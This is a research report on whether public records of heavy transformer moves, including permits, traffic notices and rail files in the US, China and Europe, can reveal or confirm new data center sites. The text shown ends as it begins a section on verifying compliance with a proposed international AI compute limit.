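The technical details fit a generator step-up transformer. According to Albero Rojas, the plant generates at 23 kV and sends power out at 230 kV. Two of the three transformers would share the load, and the third would be a spare. Each working unit would carry about 420 megawatts, well above the threshold for a large power transformer. Because the spare would normally carry no power, the number of deliveries can overstate how much capacity a site is adding.

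In 2024, Microsoft agreed to buy power from the plant for 20 years to help supply its data centers. But the transformer connects a reactor to the grid, and Microsoft's data centers can be far away, so tracking the load to the plant would have revealed nothing about where they are. Microsoft's connection to the plant was known only from the companies' announcement.

The delivery was good evidence that Constellation was spending money on the restart and had secured a part that takes years to obtain. It did not mean that the plant was about to run, because the company still needed approvals from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and a local group was challenging the restart.

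### The loads that went to Homer City

Pennsylvania disclosed nearly everything except the cargo for the loads sent to Homer City, the site of a former coal-fired power plant in the western part of the state. WPXI's *Massive superload trucks to travel through 3 Western Pennsylvania counties* (2026) reports that PennDOT named the starting terminal, roads, dates, and destination power plant, but the article describes the cargo only as "equipment." The hauler was Edwards Moving & Rigging, which also carried the Ohio transformers in 2013.

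The first load traveled on September 16, 2026. WPXI's *Onlookers gather in Delmont to watch first massive superload truck pass through* (2026) describes a vehicle more than 200 feet long, carrying over 380 tons (345 tonnes) of equipment at no more than 15 miles an hour. One couple waited more than an hour to see it, and WPXI showed it live. The station reported that the equipment was probably for a new power plant and data center project.

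PennDOT then scheduled a second load for September 21 and 22. Drivers had the starting times and detours three days ahead, according to WPXI's *2nd slow-moving superload to move through Western Pennsylvania next week* (2026). On September 23, the department announced several more loads, the first of which was due to leave on September 29, according to WPXI's *Another superload scheduled to roll through several local counties* (2026).

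At least some of this equipment was probably for gas turbines. *Homer City Energy Campus installs first equipment* (Gough, 2026) reported in November that the first two of seven GE Vernova turbines were in place after traveling by water and road. These two turbines could well have been the first two superloads, but no public account matches a turbine to a particular trip.

The planned deliveries came to more than 50 truckloads, far more than seven turbines would need if each traveled in one piece. Generators and other heavy parts probably made up some of the rest. A plant of this size also needs large power transformers, but the notices don't show whether any of the September loads was one.

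Unlike Microsoft's data center, the one planned at Homer City is part of the same development as the gas plant. Gough describes a gas plant of more than 4 gigawatts and a data and artificial intelligence center, both on the old coal plant's land. The gas plant alone will cost $10 billion. Homer City is therefore the only case here in which heavy loads led directly to a planned data center site.

The loads contributed little to that result. The developers had promoted the project openly, and Corey Hessen, the chief executive of Homer City Generation, had given the keynote at a data center and energy conference earlier in the year. Someone who knew only the weight, route and destination would have learned that heavy equipment was going to an old power plant, which could have meant a new gas plant with no data center, or repairs to the grid connection. The deliveries were more useful as evidence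 of progress, because they showed that the developer had bought major equipment and was installing it. They did not indicate which company would use the data center.

### Has anyone documented a delivery to a data center's own substation?

None of these transformers is known to have gone to a data center's own substation. Three Mile Island and Homer City are power plants, and the Warren County and Fairborn transformers went to utilities. The Maryland transformer's destination is unknown, and the purpose of the site on US 68 is unconfirmed. These moves are too few to show that deliveries to data centers are rare or leave no public record.

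The nearest thing to an example comes from a siting project rather than a transport record. AES Ohio's *Fayette Customer West 345kV Transmission Line Project* describes a line about half a mile long from an existing substation to a new delivery point near Jeffersonville, Ohio. The utility says the line will serve a new data center customer. The document includes a map and gives January 6, 2026, as the start of construction.

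A 345 kV delivery point implies transformers on the customer's side, though each may be too small to count as a large power transformer. The utility's page already gives the location, the voltage and the type of customer. AES Ohio planned to apply for approval in August 2025, five months before construction. A later traffic notice for a transformer delivery could add only the transformer's size and arrival date.

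## Does a transformer delivery point to a new substation or a data center?

A delivery by itself is weak evidence of a data center, because most large power transformers go to existing substations, power plants and new grid substations. Published figures suggest that perhaps 7 percent go to a data center's own substation. Knowing what stands at the end of the route can improve that estimate, but the most useful clues, such as a building permit, are usually enough to identify the site without the transformer.

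### Where do large power transformers go?

The US International Trade Commission (USITC) divides the users of large power transformers into utilities, independent power producers and industrial customers. A utility may need one to replace an old unit, add capacity at an existing substation or equip a new one. A power producer needs one to connect a new plant, including a wind or solar farm. Industrial customers include steelworks, chip factories and data centers that take power at high voltage.

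Some transformers go into storage first. Transformer Technology, a trade magazine, lists utility depots among the inland destinations for imported transformers, along with substations and wind-farm connection points. A spare may sit in a depot for years until a transformer fails somewhere else, so its delivery to the depot doesn't indicate where the utility will use it.

No public source counts deliveries by destination, and even the yearly total is uncertain. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Electric Grid Supply Chain Deep Dive Assessment* (2022) puts US consumption at 750 large power transformers in 2019 and cites a forecast of about 900 for 2027. The forecast includes transformers as small as 61 MVA, and the 2019 count may use a similar cutoff, so fewer would meet the usual 100 MVA definition.

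USITC measures capacity rather than units, and counts only transformers of 60 MVA or more. By its figures, US consumption rose from 148,271 MVA in 2021 to 175,750 MVA in 2023. The 2023 total would be about 880 units if the average transformer had a capacity of 200 MVA, which is only a guess. American factories supplied 29 percent of the 2023 capacity, and imports made up the other 71 percent. pv magazine reports an estimate of 80 percent for imports in 2025, though for a category that may include smaller units.

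Demand has grown much faster than these totals. The research firm Wood Mackenzie estimates that US demand for power transformers has risen 116 percent since 2019, which would raise it from 750 units to about 1,620. Factories cannot fill all those orders. The firm expected 2025 demand to exceed supply by 30 percent, pv magazine reports, which would mean about 1,250 units arrived. A round figure of 1,000 deliveries a year is close enough for the estimates below.

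### How many replace old units?

Replacement is probably the largest category, but nobody seems to have published its share. USITC names replacing aging equipment as a main source of demand without giving a percentage. *Grid-Supporting Equipment Supply Chains Constrain the Feasible Pace of Power System Expansion* (Yao and Dvorkin, 2026) models how American transformers age and wear out, and projects that replacements will make up a growing share of new transformer capacity by 2030.

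The size of the fleet and the lifespan of a transformer give a rough estimate of the share of deliveries that are replacements, but neither number is firm. Reliamag's *The Aging Transformer Fleet* traces the claim that the average large power transformer is about 40 years old to industry estimates at a 2011 trade hearing. It also notes that the Department of Energy could only guess that the fleet numbered in the "tens of thousands."

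If there are 20,000 of these transformers and each lasts 50 years, utilities would replace 400 a year, or 40 percent of 1,000 annual deliveries. The share would be 20 percent with a fleet of 10,000 and 60 percent with a fleet of 30,000. Actual replacements also come in waves, because utilities installed many units between the 1950s and the 1970s and retire them based on condition rather than age.

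A replacement can still be a sign of new demand. If a data center opens near an old substation, the utility may swap a 200 MVA transformer for a 400 MVA one, and the delivery would look like routine maintenance.

### What share goes to power plants and data centers?

Developers added 30.5 gigawatts of large power plants in 2022, according to USITC. Connecting them took roughly 30,500 MVA of step-up transformers, or 17 percent of that year's transformer consumption. That share has probably grown since. *Transformer shortages are straining America's power grid* (Dunlop, 2026) cites an estimate that demand for generator step-up transformers rose 274 percent between 2019 and 2025, more than twice the growth for substation transformers.

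The data-center share is harder to estimate. Yao and Dvorkin treat data-center transformers as a separate class, and their baseline figures imply demand of about 11,700 MVA in 2027. Many of these are small units close to the servers, but at a large site the power has to pass through a high-voltage transformer first. If each MVA on the site needed one MVA at the substation, data centers would need substation transformers equal to 7 percent of all the transformer capacity the country consumed in 2023. Spare units would raise that figure, while data centers that draw on an existing grid substation would lower it.

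Tuddenham (2026), in *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion*, reports a much larger share, with data centers accounting for potentially up to two-thirds of the expected shortfall in grid equipment. That shortfall is equipment buyers will not be able to get, and it includes converters and backup power systems, so the figure cannot serve as a base rate for transformer deliveries.

The table shows one plausible breakdown. Only the shares for power plants and data centers are based on the calculations above, and the others are illustrative.

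| Destination | Share of deliveries, percent |
|---|---|
| Existing site, as a replacement or spare | 40 |
| Existing substation, to add capacity | 15 |
| New wind or solar farm | 13 |
| New grid substation | 13 |
| Other new power plant | 7 |
| Data center's own substation | 7 |
| Factory or other industrial site | 5 |

By these numbers, a delivery is almost twice as likely to go to a new grid substation as to a data center's own substation, and nearly three times as likely to go to a new power plant. Some of those grid substations exist mainly to serve data centers, so the categories overlap.

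### A worked example with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule shows how far each new observation should change an estimate. In its odds form, the rule is:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the observation if the site is a data center ÷ chance of it if the site is anything else)

The fraction in parentheses is the likelihood ratio. An observation that is equally common at both kinds of site has a ratio of 1, so it doesn't change the odds.

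The base rate of 7 percent gives starting odds of 7 to 93. The route may end at a site that had no electrical equipment before. A data center's substation is nearly always new, so we assume this is true of 90 percent of data center deliveries. Among the other destinations, it is true of the new wind farms, solar farms and grid substations, and perhaps half of the other power plants and factories. In the table, these make up 32 out of 93, or 34 percent. The likelihood ratio is therefore 90 ÷ 34, or about 2.6.

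Next, the observer learns that at least three identical transformers are going to the same place. Data centers and grid substations both often have several. The observer also has to rule out a set of three single-phase units, which together serve as one three-phase transformer. Finally, the observer searches county records and finds a building permit for a data center within two miles. The percentages for the last two observations are illustrative.

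| Observation | Chance if a data center | Chance if anything else | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterward | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A delivery, nothing more | – | – | – | 7 to 93 | 7% |
| Empty site at the route's end | 90% | 34% | 2.6 | 1 to 5.1 | 16% |
| Three or more identical units | 60% | 30% | 2 | 1 to 2.5 | 28% |
| Data-center permit within two miles | 80% | 5% | 16 | 6.3 to 1 | 86% |

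The permit multiplies the odds by 16, compared with about five for the two observations about the move. Someone with the permit already knows that a data center is coming, so the transformer mainly helps to show how it will get its power.

The permit would be much less useful in Loudoun County, Virginia, where data centers are close together. If 40 percent of the other destinations there also had such a permit nearby, the ratio would fall to 2 and the final probability to 44 percent, though a higher local base rate would offset some of that drop. The calculation also assumes that each ratio already accounts for the earlier observations. Counting three identical deliveries separately would badly overstate the evidence.

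The base rate is likely to rise. *Data centers to triple US power equipment market to $65B* (Marshall, 2026) reports a forecast that American data centers' spending on electrical equipment could grow from $20 billion to $65 billion by 2030. If their transformer deliveries tripled relative to everyone else's, the base rate would reach 18 percent. The empty site and the identical units would then bring the probability of a data center to 54 percent, even without a permit. However, the forecast covers many other kinds of equipment, so deliveries of large power transformers may grow more slowly. They could also grow faster if data centers outbid utilities for scarce units, as Yury Dvorkin, one of the two researchers behind the shortage model, expects in Tuddenham's article.

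### Which data centers would an observer miss?

A data center can draw hundreds of megawatts without using any large power transformers. In filings with Virginia regulators, Dominion Energy has proposed data-center substations with several 84 MVA transformers, which step 230 kV down to 34.5 kV. Five of these could supply a 300-megawatt site and still provide 336 MVA if one failed.

They would still be heavy enough to need special permits. Engineers often estimate a transformer's weight from its capacity raised to the power of three-quarters, so a transformer with half the capacity weighs about 60 percent as much. The table applies that rule to the 90 MVA furnace transformer, which ships at 97 tons, and adds the 113,000-pound empty vehicle from the Houston trip. It then compares the totals with the weight thresholds of the five states listed earlier. Height, width or length could still make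 any of these loads a superload.

| Capacity, MVA | Estimated shipping weight, tons (tonnes) | Estimated gross weight, pounds | Status by weight alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 42 (38) | 198,000 | Routine in Texas and, narrowly, in Kentucky and Indiana |
| 50 | 62 (56) | 237,000 | Routine in Texas if the axles are far enough apart |
| 84 | 92 (83) | 297,000 | Above the routine limit in all five states |

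All three would be superloads in North Carolina, and all three exceed the routine maximum for a tractor-trailer in Illinois. In Texas, though, a 300-megawatt data center could receive seven 50 MVA transformers on routine permits. Those permits would be among roughly 700,000 that the state issues each year, with no bridge report to distinguish them.

Public notices leave out even more deliveries, because smaller loads cause less traffic delay. The lightest transformer move in the earlier comparison of official announcements had a reported weight of 369,400 pounds, well above the estimate for an 84 MVA unit.

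The smallest data centers may have no high-voltage transformer. A site of 10 or 20 megawatts can often use the local distribution network, with pad-mounted transformers (metal cabinets on concrete slabs) next to the buildings. These usually weigh less than 15 tons and travel on ordinary trucks. Large campuses also use them, downstream of the main substation. Invezz's *US data center electrical equipment market to reach $65B by 2030* (2026) reports that the biggest data centers' yearly demand for them will grow from 1,573 units in 2025 to 9,395 by 2030. Counting these deliveries might reveal a campus's size, but they don't appear in oversize-permit records.

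Distribution transformers make up nearly 98 percent of transformer demand by number, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Transformer troubles*. A search of import manifests for "transformer" would therefore return mostly these small units unless the researcher also filtered by weight.

The transformers for other data centers go somewhere else. The utility may install one at an existing substation several miles away and run a new line to the site. Or the data center may have its own gas plant, as at Homer City, and the heaviest loads may be turbines and generators.

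### Does the delivery come before other public records?

A project has to order its transformers early, but outsiders can't see them until late in the project. ScottMadden's *Large Loads and the Speed-to-Power Challenge* gives average waits in the second quarter of 2025 of 128 weeks for power transformers and 143 weeks for generator step-up units. According to Tuddenham, buyers waited about six months before the shortage. The order is usually private, so the longer wait leaves more time for other records to appear before the delivery.

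Meta's data center in Richland Parish, Louisiana, shows how large the gap can be. The state had owned the core of the site, a tract called Franklin Farm, since 2006 and had marketed it to manufacturers. In October 2024, the utility Entergy Louisiana asked state regulators to approve new gas plants and transmission equipment for one huge customer, identified in the filing as Laidley LLC. Meta and the state announced the project that December, and site work was due to begin the same month. The regulators approved Entergy's plan in August 2025.

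If Entergy had ordered a transformer on the day it filed and waited the average 128 weeks, the unit would have arrived around April 2027, 28 months after the announcement. Reliamag cites a range of 80 to 210 weeks for large transformers in 2024, and even at 80 weeks the unit would have arrived in May 2026. These dates are only calculations, since Entergy may already have had a transformer in stock or on order.

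| Date | Record | What the public could learn |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | State land purchase | A large site was available, with no user |
| October 2024 | Entergy's application | The parish, the scale of the demand, the power plants and lines |
| December 2024 | Announcement | Meta's name, the purpose and the exact site |
| From December 2024 | Satellite images of site work | The area of cleared ground, then each building |
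| August 2025 | Regulators' approval | That the power supply could go ahead |
| May 2026 to April 2027 | Transformer delivery, if ordered in October 2024 | The transformer's size and arrival |

The state owned the site, so the project involved no ordinary private land sale. Elsewhere, a county usually records the land sale before construction, although the buyer may be an unfamiliar company. If the land needs rezoning, the developer normally has to explain the proposed use at a public hearing. These records can appear a year or more before any heavy equipment arrives.

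Grid-connection requests are less useful for identifying data centers than for identifying power plants. Grid operators publish their queues of proposed plants, so the solar farm near US 68 has a public queue number, but utilities generally keep large customers' requests confidential. The first public sign of a data center's connection may be a proposal for a new line or substation, such as the one on AES Ohio's page for the Fayette County data center.

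Satellite images of the site also tend to be available before the delivery. The European Sentinel-2 satellites photograph most land about every five days, and anyone can download the images. At 10 meters per pixel, they can show a cleared field but not much detail of a transformer. Sharper commercial images can show the foundations and later the transformers. Dunlop, an executive writing from experience, describes finished transmission lines and substations that had to wait for equipment. At a site like that, an image would show the substation before anyone applied for the hauling permit.

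The order of events could be different for a very fast project. USITC reports that buyers pay to reserve production slots, sometimes before a design is complete. A developer with a reserved slot, or a utility with spares, could send a transformer to a site soon after buying the land. ScottMadden cites reports that construction had not begun on 60 percent of the data-center capacity planned for 2027. Any of those projects that ordered transformers on time may receive them before the buildings are ready, although the owner would probably store them.

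### How do public trackers find data centers?

The public trackers whose methods are known rely on these earlier records. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in artificial intelligence, maintains a database of the largest AI data centers. Its researchers identify sites from news reports, company statements and permits, then examine a series of satellite images of each one to see when a building got its roof or cooling equipment. They also count the cooling units and measure their fans to estimate how much heat the site can remove, which is a good guide to how much power it can use.

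Business Insider took a different approach in 2025, requesting the air-quality permits that data centers need for their backup generators. It identified 1,240 data centers that companies had built or won approval for by the end of 2024. Like a search of hauling permits, the project depended on records requests to many states. But a generator permit gives the site's address and operator and often indicates its size, while a hauling permit doesn't have to include any of these details.

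Neither Epoch AI nor Business Insider lists hauling permits, traffic notices or rail sightings among its main sources. Commercial research firms such as SemiAnalysis also use satellite images and construction records but publish less about their methods, and some may check equipment shipments privately. There is no well-known case of a tracker finding a data center by spotting a transformer being moved.

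### Discovery or confirmation?

With the records that are easy to get today, transformer moves mainly confirm sites already known from other sources. They could be more useful to someone with complete permit data. In the worked example, 70 of 1,000 yearly deliveries go to data centers. Selecting only sets of three or more identical units bound for empty sites would leave about 134 deliveries, of which 38 are for data centers. At three or four transformers per site, those 38 represent only ten or so data centers, but one researcher could check all 134 deliveries against satellite images in a few weeks.

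That search would miss 32 of the 70 deliveries, along with every data center that uses smaller transformers. It would also require collecting permits from dozens of states and the counties at the end of each route. A researcher could find cleared land in free satellite images with far less effort, and usually sooner.

Deliveries are more useful for judging whether an announced project is going ahead. Martucci (2026), in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*, reports a Goldman Sachs prediction that only 50 to 60 percent of planned data-center capacity will come online. Taking 55 percent as the starting probability that a single project will be completed gives odds of 55 to 45. Suppose, for illustration, that 90 percent of the projects that succeed have received a large transformer by a certain stage, compared with 15 percent of those that fail. A confirmed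 delivery by that stage would multiply the odds by six and raise the probability of completion to 88 percent.

The 15 percent allows for developers who run out of money, lose a permit dispute or sell the site after the transformer arrives. In a shortage, another buyer may buy the transformer, which would then need a second road move.

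## Do such moves leave the same traces outside the United States?

Governments in China and Europe collect much the same information about a heavy load as American states do, and often keep it in one file for the whole trip, but the public usually sees less of it. The online systems in China, Britain and Germany serve haulers, police and road authorities. Outsiders who want a particular permit have to request it or rely on what companies and news outlets publish.

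| Country | Who decides | What the file holds | Public access |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | The province where the trip starts, after the others on the route have reviewed it | Cargo, vehicle, axle loads, route and times | Unclear for individual permits |
| Britain | National Highways for the heaviest loads; others need only a notice | Vehicle, load and route | By request |
| Germany | An authority where the hauler is based or the trip starts | Cargo, vehicle, axle loads, dates and every road | By request, under laws that vary by state |
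| Austria (rail) | The track owner, ÖBB-Infrastruktur | A compatibility check and a schedule | Doubtful |
| Sweden | Usually the national transport agency | Normally vehicle, load and route | Open unless a secrecy rule applies |

### One permit for a trip across China

In China, a hauler needs a large-item transport permit (大件运输许可) to move an indivisible load that exceeds the normal limits. The Ministry of Transport (交通运输部) issued the main rule, *超限运输车辆行驶公路管理规定*, in 2016 and amended it in 2021. The rule covers any loaded vehicle more than 4 meters high, 2.55 meters wide or 18.1 meters long (about 13, 8 and 59 feet). A tractor-trailer with six or more axles also needs a permit if it weighs more than 49 tonnes (54 tons).

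The hauler applies to the province where the trip starts. That province has two working days to forward the application to the other provinces on the route, and each of them reviews its own roads. The first province then issues one permit for the whole trip, whereas the load that went from Houston to the Canadian border needed 13 permits.

Before 2016, haulers in China applied on paper to one province after another. The Ministry of Transport's (交通运输部) pilot plan, *跨省大件运输并联许可试点工作方案*, proposed a national online platform instead. Seven provinces and municipalities were due to finish testing it by the end of September 2016, and the rest of the country to join by the end of the year. Henan province's transport department (河南省交通运输厅, 2024) reported that Henan had handled more cross-province permits than any other province for three years in a row.

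The amount of scrutiny depends on the load. Guangdong province's transport department (广东省交通运输厅) sorts loads into three classes. Class III includes any loaded vehicle heavier than 100 tonnes (110 tons), higher than 4.5 meters, wider than 3.75 meters or longer than 28 meters. Almost every large power transformer on a trailer would fall into this class, as would many smaller ones. By the estimates in the previous section, a 50 MVA transformer and its trailer weigh about 108 tonnes (119 tons), which would be class III in China but could be routine in Texas.

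For loads of this size, the ministry's rule requires an outline drawing and an escort plan, and the highway authority has to consult the police. A decision on a cross-province trip can take up to 20 working days, plus any time needed to strengthen bridges at the hauler's expense. The rule gives priority to temporary measures, and if strengthening isn't enough, the hauler may have to build a temporary bridge or road.

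### What Chinese officials learn about a load

The application to 交通运输部's standard must include:

- the cargo's name, dimensions and weight
- the truck's make, empty weight, axle spacing and number of tires
- the dimensions and total weight of the loaded vehicle, and the load on each axle
- the start and end points, the route and the travel times

The separate cargo weight would be especially useful to an outsider, since American traffic notices often give only the gross weight. The required contents don't include the cargo's owner or the site's purpose. The shipper also has to enter the cargo's specifications and weight on a waybill for the hauler.

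Permit counts can understate the number of transformers moved. A single permit can cover up to six months of repeated trips if the vehicle, route and load stay the same and no bridge needs strengthening. The seven Wyoming transformers might have traveled on one such permit.

In Huzhou, a city in Zhejiang province, many people see the planned route before the trip. Under 湖州市人民政府's *湖州市公路大件超限三类件及通行普通公路的一、二类件运输管理服务实施细则* (2024), the permit officer consults the county transport offices, the city's road managers and the owners of the expressways on the route. For class III loads, the officer also consults the police. They all have two working days to reply, and no reply counts as consent. An office that objects must give its reasons, and a road manager who objects must also suggest another route.

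During the trip, toll stations collect weights, photographs and video that highway agencies can obtain, and the ministry's rule calls for monitoring equipment at important bridges. The rule also requires the agencies to stay in contact with makers of heavy equipment and learn their production and transport plans, so officials may know about a transformer before the hauler applies to move it.

Shanghai is making these records easier for officials to use. 上海市交通委员会's *高效办成大件运输“一件事”实施方案* (2025), a plan from the city's transport commission and police, merges the permits for highways and city streets. One file then covers the whole trip, including the last few miles, for which an American hauler often needs a separate county or city permit. A second plan, 上海市交通委员会's *大件运输许可“智能审批”实施方案* (2026), is meant to automate much of the approval process by the end of 2026. It includes a database of past routes,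 bridge calculations, road closures and police restrictions. The researchers who mapped Texas permits had to assemble a similar database themselves.

### Are Chinese permits public?

It is unclear whether any Chinese authority publishes individual permits. China's Ministry of Transport tells highway agencies to process applications online and promptly disclose "related information," but doesn't define the term.

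The rule requires agencies and road companies to make it easy for the public to look up the condition of roads, bridges and tunnels. Agencies must also offer a way to check records of illegal oversize transport. The rule has no similar clause for permits, so an agency that keeps permits off its website doesn't seem to break it.

Some permits could still appear online under a separate national policy, which requires government bodies to publish permits and penalties, normally within seven working days. The transport bureau of Guangde, in Anhui province, posted a list under this policy for March 2021 (广德市交运局, 2021). The list has columns for the facts, the legal basis, the fine and the date, and one penalty entry names a trucking company that exceeded the limits on a highway.

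A permit entry in the same style would probably name the hauler and give the permit number and period of validity. Readers could link it to a transformer only if officials also entered the cargo and the route. No published Chinese permit with those details is easy to find, but this is weak evidence that none exists, because thousands of local websites could carry such lists.

People can also request government records under a national regulation that took effect in 2008. Agencies must withhold state secrets and anything that could endanger national security, public safety, economic security or social stability, and an agency could apply those exemptions to almost any equipment for the high-voltage grid. Separate state rules may cover secret military and defense-research cargo.

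The remaining source is publicity from Chinese manufacturers, grid companies and state media, which often report deliveries to prestigious power projects. These reports can be detailed, but the companies and officials choose which moves to cover, and they are unlikely to choose a routine delivery to a data center's substation.

### Britain's notices and special orders

In British law, an abnormal load is an oversize or overweight load that cannot reasonably be divided. Most of these loads need a notice instead of a permit. The hauler notifies the police and the owners of the roads and bridges on the route, usually through an online system called ESDAL. The system covers England, Scotland and Wales, according to the *ESDAL haulier user guide* from National Highways, the government-owned company that runs England's main roads.

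Vehicles above 150 tonnes (165 tons) also need a special order. In its *Aide Memoire* (2015), Highways England (now National Highways) asks haulers to apply ten weeks ahead. The company's abnormal loads team, which acts for the Secretary of State for Transport, has discretion over approval. One of Con Edison's 98-tonne emergency transformers might not need the order, because its gross weight would be about 149 tonnes (164 tons) on a vehicle as light as the one from the Houston trip. A heavier transformer or trailer would need it.

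Officials reviewing an application also ask whether the load could go by water or rail, according to National Highways' *Notifying an abnormal load movement offline*. Using either can shorten the road trip, giving the public less time to see the transformer. Bridges also limit the choice of roads. Network Rail's *Abnormal indivisible road loads* warns that one in seven of the rail network's structures is unsuitable for abnormal loads, and that haulers must cover any damage they cause.

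ESDAL contains much of the information an outsider would want about these moves. National Highways' *Advice for authorities* says police and bridge owners can use it to follow moves in their area and view maps of proposed routes. Users have to register, and National Highways' *Abnormal loads and the ESDAL system* describes accounts for haulers and for police, road and bridge authorities.

Members of the public can instead use Britain's freedom of information laws, which cover National Highways, Network Rail, the police and local councils. These bodies normally answer requests within 20 working days. Several of them receive a copy of each notice, so someone who knows only one county on the route can ask that county's council or police force. Any of these bodies can refuse on grounds such as national security, public safety or commercial harm. As in the United States, those arguments are weaker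 once the transformer is in place.

### Germany's shared permit system

Germany's 16 states and its federal government share an online permit system called VEMAGS. Landesbetrieb Straßenwesen Brandenburg's *Genehmigungsverfahren für Großraum- und Schwertransporte im Land Brandenburg* (2025) reports that VEMAGS has handled more than 5 million applications from over 34,000 applicants and connects 2,100 authorities. Most of these applications are for loads much lighter than transformers, since trucks in Germany generally need special permission above 40 tonnes (44 tons).

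In Germany, haulers get the permit from the authority where they are based or where the German part of the trip starts. That authority then consults everyone responsible for part of the route. In Brandenburg, this can include other states, the national autobahn company, districts, towns, railways, waterway offices and the police.

VEMAGS (2025), a guide for applicants, shows that the German application form has fields for the cargo's type, dimensions and weight, the dates, the vehicle identification numbers, and the load on each axle. The route lists every road in order. One sample route leaves the autobahn and continues through small residential streets, so a single German file can contain the local roads that an American state permit leaves out.

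The hauler must also explain on the form why the load needs to go by road. If the trip is longer than 250 kilometers (155 miles) and the loaded vehicle weighs more than 72 tonnes (79 tons), the hauler must show that going at least partly by water is impossible or would cost unreasonably more. Haulers of narrower and lower loads may have to provide similar proof for rail. In the guide's sample answer, the hauler explains that neither trains nor ships can reach the destination. A real answer might describe the site or its access roads, much as Washington state's application can reveal the purpose of a move.

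The bridge checks are partly automatic. VEMAGS's *Jahresbericht 2020* describes a module, run by Bavaria, that calculates whether the bridges on the route can bear the load. The states then set the conditions for the trip, and the hauler receives them with the permit.

None of this is open to casual readers. Gesetze Bayern's *§ 2 Verfahrenszweck*, a Bavarian provision on the purpose of the system, provides for greater transparency inside and outside government, but only for registered and approved users. It also provides for case counts for each authority, but these, like the permit totals in Texas, do not describe individual loads.

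A member of the public would have to request the file under a federal or state information law, and the rules differ. Brandenburg has had a general right of access since 1998, while Bavaria asks requesters to show a legitimate interest. Authorities can withhold business secrets, and a hauler might argue that these include its customer and methods. Journalists have a separate right to information under the states' press laws, so they may be able to find out quickly what passed through a town and where it was going, even if the authority won't release the file.

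### Exceptional consignments on Austria's railways

European railways call a load like a transformer an exceptional consignment. ÖBB-Infrastruktur, the state-owned company that runs most of Austria's rail network, defines this in *Exceptional consignments* as a load that can travel only under special conditions because its size, weight or nature causes particular difficulties for the track, structures or wagons of any railway on the route.

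ÖBB-Infrastruktur first checks whether the load is compatible with its network, using IRS 50502. This International Union of Railways standard gives railways in different countries a common procedure for loads that cross borders. If the load can pass, the company writes a schedule for the trip.

That schedule is more precise than an American road permit, which normally gives a range of dates and permitted hours. More than one organization also holds it, because in Europe one company often runs the train and another manages the track. In the United States, a single railroad usually does both on its own lines.

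Public access to the rail file is doubtful. An Austrian freedom of information law that took effect in September 2025 covers state-controlled companies, but lets them withhold information if releasing it would hurt their ability to compete. Even if a request succeeded, the file might cover the move only as far as a rail siding and omit the final trip by road.

### The Swedish transformer that was too heavy for rail

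The best public account of a completed European move comes from Sweden, where Hitachi Energy makes transformers in Ludvika that usually leave by train. IPESearch's *Specialist girder frame trailer solves challenging transformer delivery* (2026) describes a new, larger model that was too heavy for Swedish railways, so the Dutch heavy-haul company Mammoet took it 130 kilometers (81 miles) by road to the port of Köping.

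Mammoet carried the transformer in a girder frame. Hitachi adjusted the transformer's design to fit, and Mammoet built an adapter for the frame. The loaded convoy was nearly 100 meters (330 feet) long and weighed more than 800 tonnes (882 tons). If the transformer made up the same share of that weight as in the American moves, it weighed roughly 360 to 460 tonnes (400 to 500 tons).

The trip took two nights. Near the factory, the convoy had to cross two railway lines where there was no road crossing. The crew had three hours to build a temporary one, get the convoy over it and clear the tracks for the next trains. Farther along, engineers scanned a stretch of road lined with oaks to find a way past without cutting them down.

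At Köping, the trailers carrying the transformer rolled onto a ship and stayed aboard for the one-day voyage to Norrköping, a larger port. A heavy-lift vessel took the transformer from there to China.

An outsider can learn the manufacturer, factory, hauler, ports and destination country from this article, but not the buyer, the final site or the transformer's capacity. Swedish records could add details about the first half of the trip. The national transport agency normally issues the permit when a load crosses several municipalities, and Sweden has long kept government files open. Anyone can request a document without giving a name or a reason, although secrecy rules can protect some of the contents.

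The second half of the journey is harder to follow. Ship-tracking data could show which Chinese port the vessel called at. If the transformer continued by road, the Chinese permit would probably give the rest of the route. The transformer's record could therefore be easy to get in one country and inaccessible in the next.

### The Gulf states

The United Arab Emirates is building a data center campus in Abu Dhabi that its developers plan to expand to 5 gigawatts. A site of that size will need many large power transformers, and most will probably come by sea. But few public documents cover heavy transport in the Gulf, so it is hard to establish who approves moving a transformer by road, what information the permit contains, or whether outsiders can get a copy. For now, ship tracking and satellite images are likely to be more useful there than permits.

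### What comes from physics, and what from law?

The convoy looks much the same everywhere because roads can bear only a limited weight under each wheel. China refuses a permit if a hydraulic platform trailer carries an average of more than 18 tonnes (20 tons) on each line of eight tires. The first Ohio transporter carried about 9 tonnes (10 tons) on every eight tires. Mammoet's trailers in Sweden had 38 lines, so the Chinese rule would have limited them to 684 tonnes (754 tons), including their load. The Swedish convoy weighed over 800 tonnes, including two tractors. If the tractors weighed 80 tonnes together, the trailers were slightly over the Chinese limit and would have needed at least two more lines.

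The core and windings of a large power transformer cannot be divided for transport in any country, so moving one by road requires a long, slow vehicle that people along the route will notice. The substation is also visible to satellites, regardless of local records laws.

Some differences come from the railways. The Swedish transformer had to go by road because it was too heavy for the country's rail network. North America's 36-axle Schnabel car could carry a similar transformer most of the way by rail, if the bridges and tunnels on the route allowed it. That move would leave fewer public records, even though American road permits are often easier to obtain than Chinese ones. Sweden may have fewer such road trips once its new 32-axle car arrives.

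A country's laws determine how many files a move creates and who can read them. China and Germany put the whole route in one file, which would make it easier to find a new substation if the file were public. The United States spreads the same information among states, counties and cities, but a researcher has a reasonable chance of getting at least some of it. India's Ministry of Road Transport and Highways has published an authorization for an individual hauler, *Notification S.O. 1408(E)* (2018), which names the company and makes it responsible for any problem during transit.

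Press freedom matters most when official records are not public. In the American cases, reporters and local residents could publish what they saw. People in China also film unusual convoys, but the government licenses news outlets and can order websites to remove posts. A lack of news reports is therefore much weaker evidence that no transformer moved in China than it would be in Ohio.

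## Could monitors rely on these traces if a builder tried to hide?

A well-funded builder could reduce or avoid most of the traces that moving a transformer leaves. The owners in the earlier cases had little to hide, and some publicized their deliveries. Monitors enforcing an international limit on AI would be looking for a builder that had promised not to build a large data center and was building one anyway. No such limit is in force, but researchers have proposed many ways to check compliance with one. These proposals barely mention transformer deliveries.

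### What verification proposals say about power equipment

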